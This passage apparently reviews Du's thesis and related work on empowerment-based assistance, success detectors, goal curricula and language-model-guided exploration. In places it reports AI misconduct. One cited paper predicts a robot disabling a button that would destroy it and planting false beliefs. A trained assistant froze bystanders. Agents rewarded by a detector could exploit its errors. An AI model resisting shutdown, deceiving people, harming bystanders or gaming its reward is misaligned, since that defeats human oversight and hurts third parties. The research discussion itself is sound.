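Myers and colleagues say that perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment is that it can conflict with the person's own goals. Their example is a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having a child for that reason. Effective empowerment reduces the problem by ignoring options that people never use, but it would still count the holiday options this family used.

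*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a long post from the alignment forums, makes the boldest case for empowerment. It argues that nearly every long-term goal requires health, knowledge, money and influence, so an AI that secures these for people would serve them whatever they value. It adds that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change, so building them into a powerful system is dangerous. On this view, a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values.

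An experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues, described in the post, shows why the planning horizon matters. An assistant that maximised another agent's choices blocked it from entering a tunnel, where the agent would have had few. With a longer horizon, the assistant stepped aside and the agent collected a large reward at the far end. A longer horizon could also fix AvE's hovering lander, since a craft with limited fuel can't hover forever. It helps less in the family example, because people gather power partly to spend it, and an assistant that values only the power has no reason to let them, however long its horizon.

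*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves the objection with an example. A person has three steps and might want any of four outcomes. The assistant can offer either an interface that brings about whichever outcome the person chooses, or a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The interface allows only 13 histories (four outcomes, each reached at one of three times, or none at all), or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore picks the switchboard, and the person can't reach any of the four outcomes. Adding switches or steps can make the gap in empowerment as large as one likes.

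AvE adds empowerment to a task reward, and that reward could be enough to correct the choice. Effective empowerment would also choose correctly here, because someone who wants only the four outcomes has no use for the switches. But effective empowerment fails in a second example, where an interface with two goals delivers the right one 90% of the time. Swapping the wiring so that each command produces the other outcome leaves the information carried by the person's choices at 0.9 bits, while their success rate drops from 90% to zero. A real person would soon notice and adapt, which the proof rules out by holding behaviour fixed, but a measure that contains no goals can't distinguish the two interfaces.

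Some researchers in shared autonomy have gone back to inferring goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) criticises copilots that only correct individual actions for not inferring the person's intended task or planning its steps, and says they may perform poorly on tasks unlike those in their training.

### Help that costs someone else

AvE's gridworld contained one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander whom the assistant has no instructions to help. They define bystander disempowerment as how much less empowerment the bystander has over a whole episode than with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 400 small grids with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four types of assistant, and trained each assistant either to empower its user or to infer the user's goal. The table gives the share of grids in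 which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower | Trained to infer the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's headline range of 27–96% covers both empowerment and goal inference. The range for empowerment alone is 27–56%. Goal inference did more harm in every row, although the difference is statistically significant only in the last two, so the problem is not a reason to return to inference. The 96% figure arose because the goal-inferring assistant learned to freeze the bystander whenever they moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated those movements as interference. The empowering assistant assumed that the bystander would wander at random, so it had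 less to gain from stopping them.

The assistants also harmed bystanders in other ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would have done nothing for the user.

The percentages need careful reading because the definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score about 50%. The grids are also tiny, and the program that generates them always starts the user in a spot where boxes can trap them. The examples are better evidence than the percentages for the claim that an assistant can hurt bystanders without any hostile aim.

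Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, on 110 further layouts in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do. Myers and colleagues had already warned that someone has to decide whose empowerment counts, and that reversing the sign of the objective would produce a tool for weakening political opponents.

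### Counting goals, mistakes and other people

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which shares an author with the switchboard proof, tries to answer all of these objections with a different measure of power. For each goal $g$ that a person might have, the robot estimates $C_g$, the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

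$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ is greater than one, which favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, as the paper suggests, two goals that a person can reach for certain are worth one bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth zero bits. The switchboard has no value on this measure because it brings no goal within reach.

Because $C_g$ depends on a model of how people behave, it can allow for their mistakes. A robot that maximises ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as possible. A robot that maximises $C_g$ would limit the number, because more options make the person more likely to pick the wrong one. The best number is roughly $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ if β again measures how reliably people choose, which gives about six options when ζ = 2 and β = 2. In one worked example, a robot that expects people to give the wrong order 10% of the time would ask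 for confirmation once before doing something final.

To combine several people, the objective gives most weight to whoever has least power:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Suppose a user and a bystander start with one bit each and ξ = 1. If the robot raises the user to ten bits and leaves the bystander with none, Yang and colleagues' simple sum rises from two to ten, while $P$ falls slightly below its starting value of zero. No gain for the user, however large, could make up for the bystander's loss, and with ξ = 2, even unlimited gains for three other people would not be enough.

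This later proposal loses part of AvE's appeal because it needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one, both of which Du and colleagues wanted to avoid. The robot still does not infer which goal a person has. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising this kind of objective could exploit the choice of goals on the list.

The paper also predicts some unwelcome behaviour. The robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because losing it permanently would leave them with less power. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach more goals. The paper recommends maximising the objective only softly, since any such formula probably misses something important about power, and recommends independent attempts to break the approach. So far, only proofs and toy examples support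 the approach, with no trained assistant or experiment with people.

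## Du's other work on where rewards come from

AvE is one chapter of Du's thesis on reward design. Du argues that as agents take on more complex tasks, a good reward function becomes both more important and harder to write. An agent can copy people instead, but good demonstrations are hard to collect, and an agent that has learned only from them may fail in situations they don't cover. Du proposes basing rewards on human input, which can be direct or indirect. Direct input is people's judgements of particular behaviour, such as whether a robot finished its task. Indirect input is general knowledge about people. AvE uses this second kind, starting from the idea that people prefer to have control.

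Du's argument against inferring goals therefore doesn't extend to all learning from people. AvE avoids guessing an unstated goal from someone's actions. If the person states the task in words, the robot has less to guess, and its main problem is telling whether it has done the task.

### Judging success from a video

Outside a game, an assistant like AvE's copilot needs another signal of success. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), the basis of the thesis chapter on direct input, describes one way to provide it. Du and seven co-authors trained Flamingo, a vision-language model that takes in images and text and produces text, to answer yes-or-no questions about short videos, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?"

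People supplied the correct answers by watching recorded attempts and marking the moment of success, with disagreements settled by majority vote. The team cut each recording into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight frames from each, and labelled a clip "yes" if the task was complete by the end of it. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so a detector that guesses scores 50%.

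The first test used a simulated house, with instructions people had written in their own words. On new recordings of familiar tasks, including some with reworded instructions, Flamingo scored 83.4%, against 80.6% for a detector designed for that environment. Human raters score about 88%, because they sometimes disagree with one another. The team also tested tasks that weren't in the training data, such as hitting a candle with a pillow when no training task involved hitting anything. On these, the specialised detector fell to 49.9% and Flamingo to 59.3%, only slightly better than chance.

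The second test used a real robot arm that inserted gears into a basket or removed them. The gears came in three sizes, so each range below covers three tasks.

| Conditions | Task | Specialised detectors | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Insert | 98.0–99.1% | 94.4–96.0% |
| As in training | Remove | 97.3–98.7% | 82.1–87.2% |
| New camera view | Insert | 50.9–78.0% | 89.7–91.0% |
| New camera view | Remove | 53.8–85.8% | 75.9–79.4% |
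| Extra objects in the basket | Insert | 71.8–88.8% | 90.6–96.1% |
| Extra objects in the basket | Remove | 92.4–93.8% | 82.4–84.7% |

Moving the camera made some of the specialised detectors useless, while Flamingo lost less than eight points on any task. Extra objects hardly affected Flamingo, but the specialised detectors were still better at judging removals. Du suspects that Flamingo was weak on removals because the training data contained five times as many insertions as removals. Both methods' scores in the first two rows are inflated because that test set included all the training episodes.

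Du credits Flamingo's robustness to its earlier training on a wide range of images and text. The comparison can't confirm this, because the specialised detectors also differed in design. Each handled one task and processed single frames.

To test whether Flamingo was accurate enough to be useful, the team used it to select successful demonstrations and trained robots to imitate them. The robots succeeded in 55–75% of attempts, depending on the task. In a harder test with the large gear, a robot trained on Flamingo's selection succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 33% for one trained on the specialised detector's selection. Using a detector to reward an agent is riskier than using it to choose among human demonstrations, because an agent rewarded whenever the detector outputs "yes" can learn to exploit its mistakes. Du writes that this problem needs more study before anyone trains agents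 that way.

The third test used first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks such as rolling dough. Flamingo scored 99% on its training videos but only 62% on new ones. Without any training on these videos, it scored 50%, the same as guessing.

Later results are mixed. In *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, Luo (2024) trained a similar detector on a different model and found it robust to new wording but less so to visual changes, so the robustness to new camera views may not be general. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested vision-language models on 2,197 real robot attempts from 14 sources. The models averaged 77%, and those fine-tuned as success detectors did worse than general-purpose ones, the opposite of what Du's team found with Flamingo. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% for a detector trained on 52,598 episodes, but the test used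 268 episodes from one model of robot.

### Choosing goals by difficulty

With a success detector, researchers can score an agent's attempts at a goal, but they still have to choose which goals it should practise. Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022) automated this choice with a game between four learning agents, a method that needs little human input. Their paper, *It Takes Four to Tango*, isn't part of the thesis.

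Two students, Alice and Bob, learn to reach goals. Two teachers, $G_A$ and $G_B$, each propose a goal in every round, and both students attempt both goals. If $R^A(g)$ and $R^B(g)$ are the rewards the students earn on goal $g$, the teachers earn

$$r_{G_A} = R^A(g) - R^B(g), \qquad r_{G_B} = R^B(g) - R^A(g)$$

Neither teacher earns anything from a goal on which the students do equally well, such as one that is very easy or impossible. If Alice earns 0.9 and Bob 0.3, $G_A$ earns 0.6 and $G_B$ loses 0.6. $G_A$ is therefore rewarded for proposing goals that Alice can already reach and Bob can't, which gives Bob challenges that are known to be possible. $G_B$ does the same for Alice. If Bob forgets how to reach a goal, the gap between the students widens, and $G_A$ is rewarded for proposing it again. The teachers also earn a bonus for proposing varied goals. They store past goals and regularly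 re-estimate how well each student would now do on them.

Du and colleagues tried the method on five simulated tasks, which included steering around walls, walking and tossing a ball. They trained the students on goals from one region and tested them on goals outside it. The method generally matched or beat three alternatives, one of which chose practice goals at random. In the hardest walking test, which required reaching a distant point quickly, only students trained by the four-agent method succeeded at all, although their walker moved partly on its torso. Each result averages only three training runs, and random goals worked well in the simpler tasks.

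The designer still has to specify the range of goals that the teachers can propose. Du and colleagues describe this as both a limitation and a safeguard, because people can use it to rule out unsafe behaviour. Within that range, the teachers choose goals only by difficulty, and their reward doesn't depend on whether a goal is worth reaching.

### Goals suggested by a language model

In an open-ended world, most things an agent could learn to do are pointless. Researchers often train agents in such worlds with an intrinsic reward, which is given for a general property of behaviour, such as novelty or the agent's own empowerment, rather than for completing a given task. Novelty is a poor guide when the world contains an endless supply of it. For example, leaves moving in the wind always form new patterns, but an agent learns nothing useful from watching them.

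Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used a language model as a source of common sense about what to try. They called the method ELLM, short for "Exploring with LLMs". It repeats these steps:

1. A program describes the agent's surroundings in words, for example a tree, some water and a sapling in the agent's inventory.
2. A language model suggests goals, such as "plant sapling" or "chop tree".
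3. The program removes any goal that the agent has already achieved in the same episode.
4. The agent acts, and the program describes in words what it did.
5. A second language model turns this description, $c$, and each remaining goal, $g_i$, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

The reward is the similarity between the description and the closest goal, if that similarity exceeds a threshold $T$:

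$$r = \begin{cases} \max_i \cos\big(E(c), E(g_i)\big) & \text{if this is above } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $E$ is the second language model, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is close to one when their meanings are similar. Step 3 was essential because the agent repeated a few easy goals without it.

One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which players gather materials, make tools and try to survive. The team expanded the agent's 17 actions to 260, many of them senseless, such as drinking a skeleton. With ELLM, the agent unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents that pursued only novelty unlocked fewer than three, while an agent rewarded for reaching goals from a list of valid ones unlocked about nine. The team then used the trained agents to guide new agents through seven tasks.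 ELLM was the only method that had some success on all seven, although results varied widely between training runs.

About 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible and possible at the time. The prompt may partly explain this, since its examples included six of the ten sensible goals for which the agent ever earned a reward. The researchers checked this with a prompt that gave only two example goals and longer instructions. The share of good suggestions fell to 34%, but the agent explored about as well.

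ELLM failed in one case much as goal inference fails when the true goal is missing from the list of candidate goals. The language model never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which players need to mine stone. The agent therefore had no reason to learn that skill or anything that depends on it. Du proposes adding a reward for novelty, or telling the language model what the agent has already achieved so that it can make better suggestions.

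The other test, Housekeep, simulates a robot that tidies rooms. The team used four rooms with five misplaced objects each, and used opinions collected from people in an earlier project to decide where each object belonged. The language model answered yes or no for every combination of object and place. It rejected 88–94% of the wrong combinations but accepted only 50–88% of the right ones. During initial training, ELLM tidied better than the alternatives in three of the four rooms. It did best in the two rooms where the language model accepted the most correct places. Some of the model's supposed errors were reasonable, such as accepting the living room table as a place for a vase.

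Other researchers have since given language models similar roles. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups such work into systems where the model designs rewards and systems where it helps choose what the agent does next.

### What people do when nobody gives them a goal

The last study in the thesis compares how people and artificial agents explore. Du and co-authors had 51 children and 24 adults play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without a score or stated aim. For each player, they calculated entropy (the variety of situations the player encountered), information gain (how much the player learned by trying new things) and empowerment. Du reports in the thesis that people who explored more successfully generally scored higher on all three measures.

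Lidayan, Du and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025). They kept only the 26 children who were at least eight, because the game had seemed too hard for younger ones. Players with higher entropy and empowerment still tended to unlock more achievements, but information gain was no longer linked to achievements. They had also changed the formula for information gain, so the smaller sample may not be why that link disappeared.

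Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising throughout play. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for variety early in training and for control later. They didn't test this, and no agent in the study received a reward for empowerment.

The thesis lists a preference for being empowered among the things we know about people, and this study is its closest test of that claim. But the players explored alone, so the study measured control they gained through their own actions. Nobody offered them help or asked whether they wanted any. A child who enjoys working out how to make a tool might be annoyed by an assistant that removes the obstacles. The players also had no assigned task, whereas AvE is meant for people who already have a goal.

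The correlation doesn't show that the players were seeking control. Unlocking an achievement means making something new happen, which tends to increase measured empowerment whatever the player's motive. The formula adds up empowerment over every situation in the game and treats untried actions as if they gave little control. Players who try more things therefore tend to score higher, so part of the correlation may come from how the researchers defined the measure.

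### Human and AI feedback

Du ends the thesis by asking which kinds of human input work best. Researchers mostly rely on demonstrations and on people's judgements of recorded behaviour, and neither suits every task. Du asks how people could correct an agent more immediately, and whether other general objectives like empowerment could serve as rewards. It is also unclear whether reward functions learned from people's preferences capture what those people intended. Even if they do at first, people's aims change, and developers need ways to update the reward when that happens or when they discover a mistake.

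Feedback from AI systems is cheaper than feedback from people, but Du asks how to make sure the two agree. *Housekeep* shows how hard this can be to check. In one room, the language model accepted only half of the placements that people considered correct, but the people probably disagreed about some of them too. Judging whether a robot completed its task is usually simpler than judging where a vase belongs, yet the 77% average in *FailBench* suggests that AI judges were still unreliable at it in 2026.

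Du also writes that the input behind a reward should represent everyone the system affects, directly or indirectly. AvE's reward falls short of this because it includes the empowerment of only the person being helped.
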